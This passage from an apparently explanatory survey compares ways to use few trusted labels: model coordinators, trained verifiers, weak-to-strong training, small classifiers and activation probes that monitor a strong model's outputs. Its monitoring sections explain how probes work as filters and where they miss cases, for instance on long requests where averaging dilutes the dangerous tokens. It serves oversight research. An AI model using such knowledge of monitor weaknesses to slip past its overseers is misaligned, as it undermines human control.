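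With short answers and minimal reasoning, the Conductor averaged 72.4% on four tasks, compared with 64.1% for the best single model. Extra calls don't explain this, because no single model averaged more than 64.5% when it revised its answer up to five times. The lead was smaller when the models could reason at full length, with the Conductor averaging 77.3% on seven tasks and GPT-5 74.8%. Much of the first gain may therefore come from making up for the limits on reasoning.

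A 3B version of the Conductor learned to pick the same strong models as the 7B version but scored lower on programming problems. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the 7B version's better instructions, so the Conductor helps through its instructions as well as its choice of models. On the programming problems, the Conductor learned to have Gemini and Claude plan the solution and GPT-5 write the final code.

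Sakana's other system, *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains far fewer parameters. It has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters, about as many as a rank-2 LoRA for one weight matrix of the size described earlier. The system feeds the conversation so far into a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A small added layer uses that model's internal state, not the text it writes, to pick one of seven strong models and one of three roles: planning, doing the work or checking it. The process ends when a checker accepts the answer or after five turns.

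With so few parameters, *TRINITY* can learn by trial and error. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm makes about 32 random variations of the current parameters, tests each one 16 times, and moves towards the average of the best. Xu and colleagues compared this with other training methods:

| Training method | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 25.3 | 45.9 |
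| Random search | 37.4 | 79.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.2 | 78.6 |
| Evolution | 61.5 | 88.0 |

The poor result for reinforcement learning is specific to this design, since the Conductor learned well with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning was competitive in programming, but it requires labels showing which model is best for each question. To get them, Xu and colleagues had all seven models answer 7,000 questions three times each, which took 147,000 calls. Evolution used 1,500 to 40,000 complete runs of the system, and its programming data consisted of 400 problems.

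*TRINITY* scored 86.2% on recent programming problems when the strong models had no limit on length, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5. Its advantage was slight on kinds of task it hadn't trained on. It solved 50.0% of the 2025 AIME, one problem more than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tied with Claude on a second programming test.

*Sakana Fugu* describes a product that Sakana AI has since built from this research, a trained coordinator that customers use as if it were a single model. The company says the stronger version performs on a par with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview without using either, but the comparison relies on scores that the other companies reported for their own models. According to the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), customers can exclude particular providers or models without retraining the coordinator. A coordinator therefore depends less on any one model than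 a fine-tuned copy does.

A coordinator can improve on the best single model only if another model gets right some questions that the best one gets wrong. Suppose one strong model agrees with the consultant on 74 of the 100 letters and another on 72, and both are right on 61. A perfect coordinator would then get 85 right. But only the first model is right on 13 letters and only the second on 11, so the department would have just 24 letters from which to learn when to prefer the second model.

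## How much data does a trained checker need before it beats fine-tuning the solver?

The department had little data for training a coordinator because its two models disagreed usefully on only 24 letters. A checker, which chooses between answers instead of models, can also have too little training data. In the best-known comparison, a trained checker clearly beat fine-tuning when both had 7,500 labelled problems, but it did not help when the training set was small.

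### Picking the best of 100 solutions

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, ran this comparison at OpenAI with GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired people to write 8,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, a dataset called GSM8K, and kept about 1,000 of them for the test. For direct fine-tuning, they trained a model on the worked solutions for 20 passes and let it write one solution to each test problem. The checker, which they call a verifier, took more steps:

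1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on the worked solutions for two passes.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to every training problem, and label each one correct if it ends in the right answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, for one pass on these solutions to predict which are correct.
4. For each test problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

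Software labels the solutions in step 2, so 7,500 problems yield 750,000 labelled solutions with no further human work. The worked solutions matter in step 1 because the 6B model, as described earlier, lost three-quarters of its accuracy when it was trained to give only final answers.

The generator trains for only two passes because more training makes its attempts too similar. Over 100 passes, the 6B model's single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply. That drop limits the verifier, which can only pick a right answer if the generator has produced one.

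With the full training set, the 6B model with a verifier slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175B model. The 175B model with a verifier solved 55% of the problems, nearly twice the accuracy of fine-tuned GPT-3, according to OpenAI.

### Why the verifier failed on small training sets

Cobbe and colleagues plot the effect of training set size but don't state how many problems verification needs to overtake fine-tuning. The number is somewhere below 7,500 for both model sizes, and it is lower for the 175B models than for the 6B ones. The experiment therefore gives no threshold that the hospital department could compare with its 100 letters.

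"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" attributes the failure to the verifier memorising final answers when it is trained on few problems. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies each of 16 people gets, and the answer is 6. If 20 of the generator's 100 solutions end in 6, the verifier can label all 100 correctly by remembering that answer, without following the arithmetic. A set of 500 problems would provide 50,000 labelled solutions but only 500 answers to remember. With thousands of problems, memorising takes longer, so the verifier has more chance to learn what sound reasoning looks like.

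The design of the verifier affects how easily it memorises. The standard version makes a prediction vₜ after every token of a solution, and training minimises

Σₜ (vₜ − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A version that made a single prediction at the end of each solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted. It nearly caught up when Cobbe and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

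The generator may also have contributed to the failure. It was a GPT-3 model trained for two passes through a few hundred problems, which could have left it hardly able to write a correct solution, while the fine-tuned solver had 20 passes through the same problems. We can't tell from the published curves how much of the failure came from the verifier and how much from the solutions it had to choose from.

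Cobbe and colleagues don't explain why larger verifiers need fewer problems. A plausible reason is that the 175B model had learned more arithmetic in pretraining, so it had less to learn from the labels. It also had a better generator, because each verifier was the same size as its generator.

When they varied the two sizes separately, a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspect that the verifier relies on rough signs of a bad solution rather than checking it thoroughly. That worked for the weak solvers of 2021, but a strong solver's mistakes may be harder to spot. In *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trained verifiers to choose between attempted bug fixes, a 30B verifier did no better than an 8B one when an 8B model wrote the fixes. When a 32B model wrote 16 fixes per bug, the larger verifier's choices succeeded 58.8% of the time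 and the smaller one's 56.6%.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect verification to do relatively better as data grows. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that copy expert solutions with methods that learn from scores on the model's own attempts. It proves that, as the amount of data and the computation H available per question grow, learning from scores outperforms copying by a factor related to √H, so quadrupling H would double the gap. But reinforcement learning on the solver itself also learns from scored attempts, so the theorem is a stronger argument against imitation than for a separate checker.

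### One hundred attempts against one

The system with the verifier generates 100 solutions per test problem, while the fine-tuned model generates one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that pretraining the 175B model took 26 times as much computation as pretraining the 6B model that matched it, and that training the verifier added only about 0.05% to the pretraining computation. But the system with the verifier uses more computation at test time. If computation per token is proportional to model size, generating 100 solutions with a 6B model takes 3.4 times as much computation as generating one with a 175B model, and about seven times as much if we include running a 6B verifier on all of them.

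More attempts don't always help. The 6B system's performance improved as the number of solutions per problem rose to 400 and then got worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

A fairer baseline would let the fine-tuned model vote over the same number of attempts, as Yue and Qu (2026) did in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*. Their solver was Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA on 4,901 correct solutions to geometry problems. Their verifier was another copy of the same model, trained on 31,701 solutions to 3,338 problems, with each solution labelled by whether its final answer was correct. The solver wrote 16 solutions per test problem, and the table shows how often each way of choosing among them gave the right answer.

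| Method of choosing | 184 hard problems | 441 harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 42.9 | 33.6 |
| Solution with the highest verifier score | 52.2 | 36.5 |
| Vote weighted by verifier scores | 53.4 | 38.0 |
| Perfect choice | 79.4 | 68.9 |

On the first set, the verifier added 10.5 points to voting, so a checker can be worth having even after fine-tuning the solver. A 32B verifier added another 4.2 points. On the harder set, the 7B verifier added 4.4 points to voting. A single solution to those problems was right 24.2% of the time, so about two-thirds of the total gain over a single solution came from voting alone.

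Both sets leave a large gap below a perfect choice, and most of it comes from problems that the solver rarely gets right. The weighted vote picks the answer a with the largest total

Σ pᵢ^α

where the sum runs over the solutions that end in a, pᵢ is the verifier's estimate that solution i is correct, and α is a setting, usually 2 here. Suppose one solution ends in the correct answer, 12, with a score of 0.9, and five end in 15 with scores of 0.5. The totals are 0.81 and 1.25, so the vote picks 15. On the harder set, when only one of the 16 solutions was right, the weighted vote found it 4.9% of the time. Taking the highest-scoring solution worked better in those cases but still found it only 14.8% of the time. When at least three solutions were right, the weighted vote succeeded 75.6% of the time.

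Increasing the number of solutions from eight to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote's accuracy stayed at 38%.

### Checkers that write out their reasoning

The verifiers described so far output only a number. A reasoning model can be trained with far fewer labels to write a critique of each step before giving its verdict. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as right or wrong. They used QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, to critique these solutions, and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human marks at every step. They then fine-tuned reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on these critiques to produce checkers called ThinkPRM. Training the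 largest took 4.5 hours on one A100 GPU.

The 1,000 critiques rely on about 8,000 human marks. Khalifa and colleagues also trained conventional verifiers from the same base models on all 712,000 marks. ThinkPRM was better at finding the first wrong step, by up to 8 points of F1, a score that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. It also chose better answers. When the 1.5B checker guided Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through competition problems, accuracy was about 5 points higher than with the conventional verifier. This training covered only mathematics, but ThinkPRM also led by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming. These answer-selection tests were small, and the physics lead was seven questions out of 86.

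ThinkPRM needs few labels partly because its base models could already check mathematics, though unreliably. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted them without fine-tuning, the models often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, or solved the problem themselves without giving a verdict on the solution. Fine-tuning the 1.5B model raised its F1 by more than 70 points, and much of that must have come from learning to finish with a readable verdict. The training elicited an ability the model already had, as did training a small Qwen model on a single mathematics problem, which taught it to finish its solutions.

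Written reasoning also seems to keep a checker from learning shortcuts. *CoVerRL* (2026) trained a 1.7B model without labels to solve problems and verify its own solutions. When the researchers removed the reasoning from its verification, its verdicts became much less accurate. Within 100 training steps, its replies shrank from over 500 tokens to little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong".

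A checker built on a current reasoning model therefore probably wouldn't fail on small datasets for the reason Cobbe and colleagues gave. The model doesn't have to learn what correct mathematics looks like from a few hundred final answers, and a critique is harder to memorise than a number. But direct fine-tuning has benefited from better base models too. The 32B model that improved greatly after training on 29 worked solutions needed fewer examples than any checker described here.

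The main ThinkPRM experiments compare checkers with one another and with voting, but not with a solver fine-tuned on the same data. They also leave out a simpler alternative, which is to have the checker's base model solve the problems directly. The base models were trained to solve mathematics problems, and the 1.5B one may have been better at them than the Llama model it was checking. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one copy of a reasoning model as a solver and another as a checker, using the same 100, 500 and 1,000 problems, and allow both systems the same number of tokens per test problem.

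The type of label also matters. Khalifa and colleagues built one training set of 65,000 critiques that matched the human marks on every step, and another of 128,000 that only had to be right about the final answer. The smaller set produced a much better checker. The department has only the consultant's final categories, so it would have to ask the consultant to mark each reasoning step. If the strong model's reasoning about each letter has eight steps, that would be 800 marks for the 100 letters. The smallest set that Khalifa and colleagues tried had about 4,000 marks, and training on more than 1,000 critiques improved their checkers further.

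### Prompting a strong model to do the checking

A strong model can check answers without training, so all 100 letters can be used to measure how well it checks. But Khalifa and colleagues found that their trained checkers did better than the same models when only prompted, even when the prompted models were allowed to reason for longer. With equal numbers of tokens, the trained checker led by 7.2 points on a set of mathematics solutions, and the prompted one got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Those models had at most 32 billion parameters, though, and a current frontier model might check well without training.

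A strong model can also be too strict to be a good selector. Yue and Qu gave GPT-5.4 two solutions to each of 195 geometry problems, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. Without knowing the right answer, the model judged each solution separately on whether its reasoning followed from the given facts. It rejected all 195 solutions with wrong answers, but also 181 of those with right answers. The solution with the right answer got the better verdict in 16 pairs and the worse verdict in two, and the other 177 pairs were ties.

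Many of those rejections were probably justified. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked, although only eight were rejections. About 12% of the rejections involved diagram details that the text didn't fully specify, so GPT-5.4 may have wrongly rejected some of those solutions. If most of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, labelling solutions by their final answers teaches a verifier to approve many faulty geometry solutions. Cobbe and colleagues noted the same weakness in their own labels.

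The wording of the instruction also affects the result. In the ThinkPRM experiments, rewording a small part of it changed a prompted checker's F1 by as much as 3 or 4 points. The department could use some of its letters to choose the wording.

When software can test a rule, the labels can be used to write a program instead of training a model. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) has a language model draft checking functions in Python, then uses labelled examples to search for better ones. The final checkers had between one and six functions, and the search raised F1 by up to 55 points over the first draft. Those figures are for the best run after tuning, so a typical run would gain less. For the department, one function could flag a letter if it mentions unexplained weight loss but the strong model hasn't marked it urgent. The consultant could read the rule and correct it.

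### Using the checker to train the solver

A checker can also provide the rewards for fine-tuning the strong model, so the model doesn't have to generate many answers to every new question. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models with no further training in this role. Qwen3-8B scored 0.46 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, when Grok 4.20 graded its answers during reinforcement learning, and 0.45 when the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B graded them.

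A grader's score on labelled examples didn't reliably predict how well it would train another model. GPT-oss-20B had a higher F1 as a grader than Grok 4.20, yet the model it trained scored only 0.37. Qwen3-8B had an F1 of about 0.76, but the models it trained ended below their starting scores. If the department trains on a checker's verdicts, it needs to set aside some of the consultant's letters to test the finished solver.

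*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) uses its labels to train a checker before fine-tuning the solver. The solver attempts a small set of labelled questions, and a lightweight checker learns from which attempts were right. The solver then answers a large set of unlabelled questions and trains on the answers that the checker approves with the most confidence. The checker's mistakes do more damage here than when it only ranks answers, because the solver learns from the wrong answers that the checker approves.

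Checking a long solution can be easier than writing one, but checking which of three categories is right for a referral letter is the same task as sorting the letter. The department would in effect be training a classifier, and might no longer need the strong model's answer.

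## With few trusted labels, which model should be trained to classify or monitor?

Classifiers are also useful for checking what a strong model writes. Suppose the hospital department has its strong model draft replies to the referring doctors. The model writes thousands of drafts, but the consultant only has time to mark 100 as safe or unsafe to send. A monitor, meaning a classifier that checks another model's inputs or outputs, has to judge the rest. Researchers who study AI oversight expect this situation to become more common, because trusted labels become harder to get as a model's work becomes harder to check.

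The department can fine-tune a strong model as its monitor, train a small classifier, or train a probe, which is a tiny classifier that reads a strong model's internal calculations. If 5% of the drafts are unsafe, a random sample of 100 labeled drafts will contain only about five unsafe ones to learn from.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

When trusted labels are few, one option is to add many weak ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels can outperform the weak model. The weak model stood in for people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

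They fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on true labels to find the best score it could reach, the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how close the student comes to that ceiling:

PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model is right 70% of the time, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 0.5.

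On 22 text classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues argue that this is because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to elicit the ability. The weak model's mistakes also seem hard to learn, since larger student models copied fewer of them than smaller ones did. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

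Adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, greatly improved results on text classification. With the smallest weak model and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made little difference or did harm on some datasets, particularly when the two models were close in size.

Too much training on weak labels teaches the student the weak model's mistakes, sometimes within the first pass through the data. On text classification, stopping when the student did best on true labels gave a PGR 0.10 higher than stopping when it best matched the weak labels. Burns and colleagues call using true labels this way cheating, because their experiment assumes that nobody has any. But the department has 100, so it could legitimately use some to decide when to stop.

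With true labels, putting five examples in the prompt did about as well on many of the tasks as fine-tuning the largest models. The department should therefore try a prompt before collecting weak labels.

### Dividing a budget between weak and trusted labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a budget between trusted and weak labels. They priced a trusted label at $1 and, in their main experiments, a weak label at 10 cents. These prices are hypothetical, and a real expert label could cost far more.

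Mallen and Belrose used Qwen-1.5 0.5B to produce the weak labels and Llama-3 8B as the strong model. They turned standard language tests into yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets half of them right. They first fine-tuned the strong model on the weak labels with LoRA, then on a separate set of trusted labels, ending each stage when the score on a validation set stopped improving. They counted the validation labels towards the budget, which many studies of small datasets neglect to do.

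The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tests of commonsense reasoning and reading.

| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then trusted ones | 60 | 70 | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Fine-tuning with two examples in every prompt | 63 | 75 | 77 | 84 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning with trusted labels for the least certain examples | 60 | 70 | 79 | 82 | 87 |
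| Weakly labelled examples in the prompt, no training | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Best share of weak labels (first method) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget regimes. Up to about $64, buying only weak labels is best, because the budget doesn't cover enough labels of either kind to finish training the model. Between about $256 and $512, a mixture is best, because weak labels are useful until the model has learned most of what it can from them, after which trusted labels improve it more per dollar. From about $1,024, trusted labels alone are enough. The table still has 30% weak labels at $1,025, but at 10 cents each they account for only about 4% of the budget.

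With a budget of $257, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 trusted ones, but it was only modestly better than buying a single kind of label. With two examples in every prompt, the mixture reached 77%, while spending $65 on weak labels alone gave 75%. When weak labels cost 50 cents, the best use of $257 was to buy only trusted labels, which gave 73%. That figure is very imprecise, with a standard deviation of 10 points across repeated runs.

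Adding two examples to every prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same cost. Weakly labelled examples worked about as well in the prompt as trusted ones, probably because they only have to show the model what the task is. Label quality mattered a lot for fine-tuning, however.

The third method in the table uses the model's uncertainty to decide which examples the experts should label. After training on weak labels, the model assigns a probability to each remaining example, and the experts label the ones closest to 50%. This was the best method at $257, but the experts can't start until the first round of training ends.

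Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU exam questions with two possible answers, using weak labels that were 70.2% accurate. Training on 256 or 1,024 trusted labels brought out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but didn't reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten trusted labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so weak labels offered no further benefit.

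The ten examples probably contributed little to that 92%. The Llama models were base versions, trained only to predict text, and had to learn a new output layer from scratch. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to answer questions, and the model kept its existing output layer. Mallen and Belrose mention both differences as possible explanations. In *Weak-for-Strong*, fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 128 exam questions did no better than putting five in the prompt.

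### The 8,000 labels outside the budget

Mallen and Belrose trained their weak labeller on 8,000 true labels per task, but none of their budgets includes these labels. At $1 each, they would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. Some of the weak labels are for the same 8,000 examples, and the labeller was presumably more accurate on these because it had seen the right answers in training. Burns and colleagues also trained their weak models on true labels.

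Anyone with 8,000 trusted labels would do better to train the strong model on them, since about 4,000 were enough to reach 87% or 88%. The three regimes therefore apply to someone who already has a source of cheap labels, such as junior staff or an existing classifier. They don't show that a department with 100 trusted labels should use them to train a labeller. A small model trained on 100 drafts would make many more mistakes than one trained on 8,000, and the strong model could learn from the same 100 drafts directly.

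A prompted model is a more realistic source of weak labels because it needs few or no trusted labels. The main cost of its labels is then running the model.

### Weak labels for unfamiliar data

A weak labeller may also have learned from data unlike the examples it has to label. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the strong model trained on those labels did worse than the weak one. A labeller trained on another hospital's drafts could cause the same problem.

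Jeon and colleagues propose training several weak models and learning which to trust. The strong model first trains only on examples that all the weak models label the same way. The method then adjusts the weight of each weak model's labels as the strong model trains. On unfamiliar data, this method beat the best alternative by more than 30%, and it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model without using any true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead trains the strong model to predict which questions it can answer, and uses weak labels only for the others.

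In 2026, AI agents found methods that recovered far more of the gap, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better, with a 0.5B model as the labeller and a 4B model as the student. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing and testing methods, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. One method that reached 0.93 looks for a pattern in the student's internal calculations that separates better replies from worse ones, and gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this pattern.

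The agents in these experiments still relied on trusted labels. They could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR calculated from the true labels, so those labels influenced every choice the agents made. Under Perez and colleagues' counting rule, all of those labels count toward the number used. With only 100 labels, such a search could easily select a method that scored well by chance.

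The methods also worked less well in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on checking mathematics but 0.47 on checking code, and the second best made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could be chance.

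### A small classifier in place of the strong model

Small classifiers are much cheaper to run than strong models, which matters if the department wants to check every draft. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) compared small classifiers with prompted models on three political datasets. The models scored survey answers for fear of immigration, campaign advertisements for negativity, and speeches in Congress for grandstanding.

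The labels were comparisons, in which people had read two texts and picked, for example, the more negative one. The main small model was DeBERTa-v3-large, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest prompted models. Licht and colleagues trained it to give each text x a score r(x), using the loss

−log σ(r(x_high) − r(x_low))

Here x_high is the text that people picked, x_low is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If x_high scores 2 and x_low scores 1, the model gives x_high a 73% probability of being picked, and the loss is 0.31. After training, the model can score a single text on its own.

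The table shows the rank correlation with scores based on the human comparisons. A correlation of 1 means the model puts the texts in the same order as people did.

| Model | Training pairs | Fear of immigration | Negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 500 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 500 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
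| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 2,000 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Best prompted model | none (5 examples in the prompt) | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

With 500 pairs, DeBERTa had a higher correlation than the best prompted model only on grandstanding, by 0.01. The results varied by about 0.04 between repeated measurements, so this is effectively a tie. On the same dataset, the best prompted model was better at picking the more grandstanding of two speeches (69% against 64%), and its scores were closer to the human ones. With 2,000 pairs, DeBERTa had a higher correlation than the prompted model on two of the three datasets.

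The table also compares small and larger models fine-tuned on the same labels. With 500 pairs, neither DeBERTa nor the 8B Llama model was consistently better. With 2,000 pairs, DeBERTa was ahead on all three datasets because it had improved and Llama had not. Licht and colleagues chose each model's learning rate on a validation set, so an obviously bad learning rate is unlikely to explain Llama's results.

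The form of the labels mattered too. Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to directly predict each text's score, which they calculated from the human comparisons. This regression model needed more data than the one trained on pairs, and its error rose and fell erratically as they added examples. If the department wants to rank drafts by risk, it could have the consultant say which of two drafts is more dangerous instead of giving each a mark out of ten.

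A small classifier can also learn from a larger model's labels. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, tested this with BERT, a small model from 2018, on posts that people had labelled as hateful or not. They trained BERT on one dataset and adapted it to another, using labels from Llama-3 8B, from people, or from both. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful post a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over six pairs of datasets:

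| Human labels from the new dataset | BERT without Llama's labels | BERT with Llama's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Llama scored 0.874 when it judged the posts directly. Adding Llama's labels to 200 human labels raised BERT's AUC by 0.100, but adding the 200 human labels to Llama's raised it by only 0.004. Someone with so few trusted labels might therefore do better to use them for testing the classifier than for training it.

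Human labels helped more as their number grew, partly because they corrected Llama's mistakes. Llama was wrong on 7% of the posts it labelled with confidence in one dataset and 35% in another. Depending on the pair of datasets, some combination of human and Llama labels needed 200 to 800 human labels to beat the best method without any. Choosing which posts people should label made little difference on average, although choosing the ones Llama was least certain about helped with one of the datasets.

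This crossover point isn't a general rule. On one dataset's official test set, BERT still trailed Llama by at least 0.08 after 2,000 human labels. It also trailed on ToxiGen, another collection of hateful and harmless text. A much weaker labeller, OLMo-1B, improved BERT by only 0.032 with 200 human labels and not at all with 2,000. BERT also had a head start that most departments would lack, since Shubeli and colleagues first trained it on 2,000 to 7,334 human labels from a different hate speech dataset.

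Some of the best-known results for small models come from much larger training sets. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned 0.5B model scored 0.83 at identifying how two people, places or things in a sentence are related, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4. Each training run used up to 200,000 labelled examples, while GPT-5.4 had a minimal prompt and no examples.

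### Reading the strong model's activations

A small classifier has to interpret each draft by itself, but a strong model that reads the draft has already done much of that work. At every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, while the strong model stays frozen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

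p = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one layer, n is the number of tokens, and w is an equally long list of weights. w · xⱼ is the sum you get by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Training changes only w and the constant b, using the same cross-entropy loss as fine-tuning. Suppose b is 0 and a draft has four tokens, for which w · xⱼ is 3, −1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the probe gives the draft a 62% probability of being unsafe.

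Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, so a linear probe for it has 8,193 parameters. A rank-1 LoRA for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million. A probe therefore has far fewer ways to fit accidental patterns, and training it can't damage the strong model's knowledge or its tendency to reason.

Even so, 8,193 parameters are more than enough to fit 100 labels perfectly. Probes can work with so few labels because the strong model often already represents the distinction clearly, and penalising large weights makes training favour such clear differences. A simpler probe skips the optimisation and sets w to the average activation on unsafe drafts minus the average on safe ones.

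Probes also make it easier to cross-validate on a small dataset. The department has to run the strong model only once on the 100 drafts and save the activations. It can then train each probe in seconds, so testing many settings takes little extra compute. Trying hundreds of probes would still inflate the best score, though.

A probe needs access to activations, which providers of closed models don't offer to outsiders. The department could run an open-weight model on the closed model's drafts and train a probe on the open model's activations, but it would then have to pay to run the open model on every draft.

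### Probes compared with fine-tuned and prompted monitors

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared how well all three kinds of monitor detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using conversations that GPT-4o had written and labelled. They fine-tuned several smaller models on the same data, and prompted models of up to 70 billion parameters without fine-tuning them. They tested the monitors on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots.

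The best probes averaged an AUC above 0.91. They scored higher than the 1B models and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but lower than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of the larger monitors. This estimate assumes the 70B model is already processing the conversation for another purpose, so obtaining its activations takes no extra computation.

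McKenzie and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. Probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned 1B model to reach a given AUC, and fewer than a fine-tuned 8B model. The simple probe that averages over tokens did best with the least data. More complex probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, overtook it once they had enough examples. This is the most direct evidence here that methods with fewer parameters work better when there are fewer labels. But the paper reports no fine-tuned version of the 70B model itself, and larger models often need fewer examples, as Mallen and Belrose found.

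Adding a few examples from the place where the monitor will work to the artificial training data helped the probes a lot. They improved with 32 such examples, and with more they beat the prompted 70B model. Training first on the artificial data was still useful with 256 real examples. The department could do the same by having a model write safe and unsafe drafts, training a probe on those, and then training it further on the consultant's 100 examples. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned models the same extra examples, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of monitor would gain most from them.

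A monitor with an average AUC above 0.91 can still miss many cases. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best of the other monitors caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 drafts were unsafe, the probe would catch 43 of them at those rates and raise 99 false alarms, so most of the drafts it flagged would be safe.

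A probe is therefore often more useful as a first filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes such a system at Google DeepMind, which screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each request. The system treats requests with very low scores as harmless and those with very high scores as harmful, and a prompted model judges only the rest.

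The best probes alone were about as accurate as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe for most requests and sending about 8% to Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. In another comparison, combining the probe and Flash did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since used what it learned to put probes into the public versions of Gemini.

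The department could use the same arrangement, with the consultant in place of the prompted model. Each draft the consultant checks would also give the department a new trusted label. These labels would come mostly from uncertain cases, though, so the department would still need labels for some randomly chosen drafts to measure how often the monitor is wrong.

### When new data differ from the labelled data

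Most monitors have to handle data unlike their training examples, and probes can fail badly on it. In experiments by Kramár and colleagues, probes trained on short requests did poorly on long ones. This is partly because averaging scores across a long request dilutes the few high ones. If ten dangerous tokens each score 5 in a request of 20 tokens and the rest score 0, the average is 2.5 and the probe gives a 92% probability that the request is dangerous. In a request of 10,000 tokens, the same ten bring the average to only 0.005 and the probability to almost exactly 50%.

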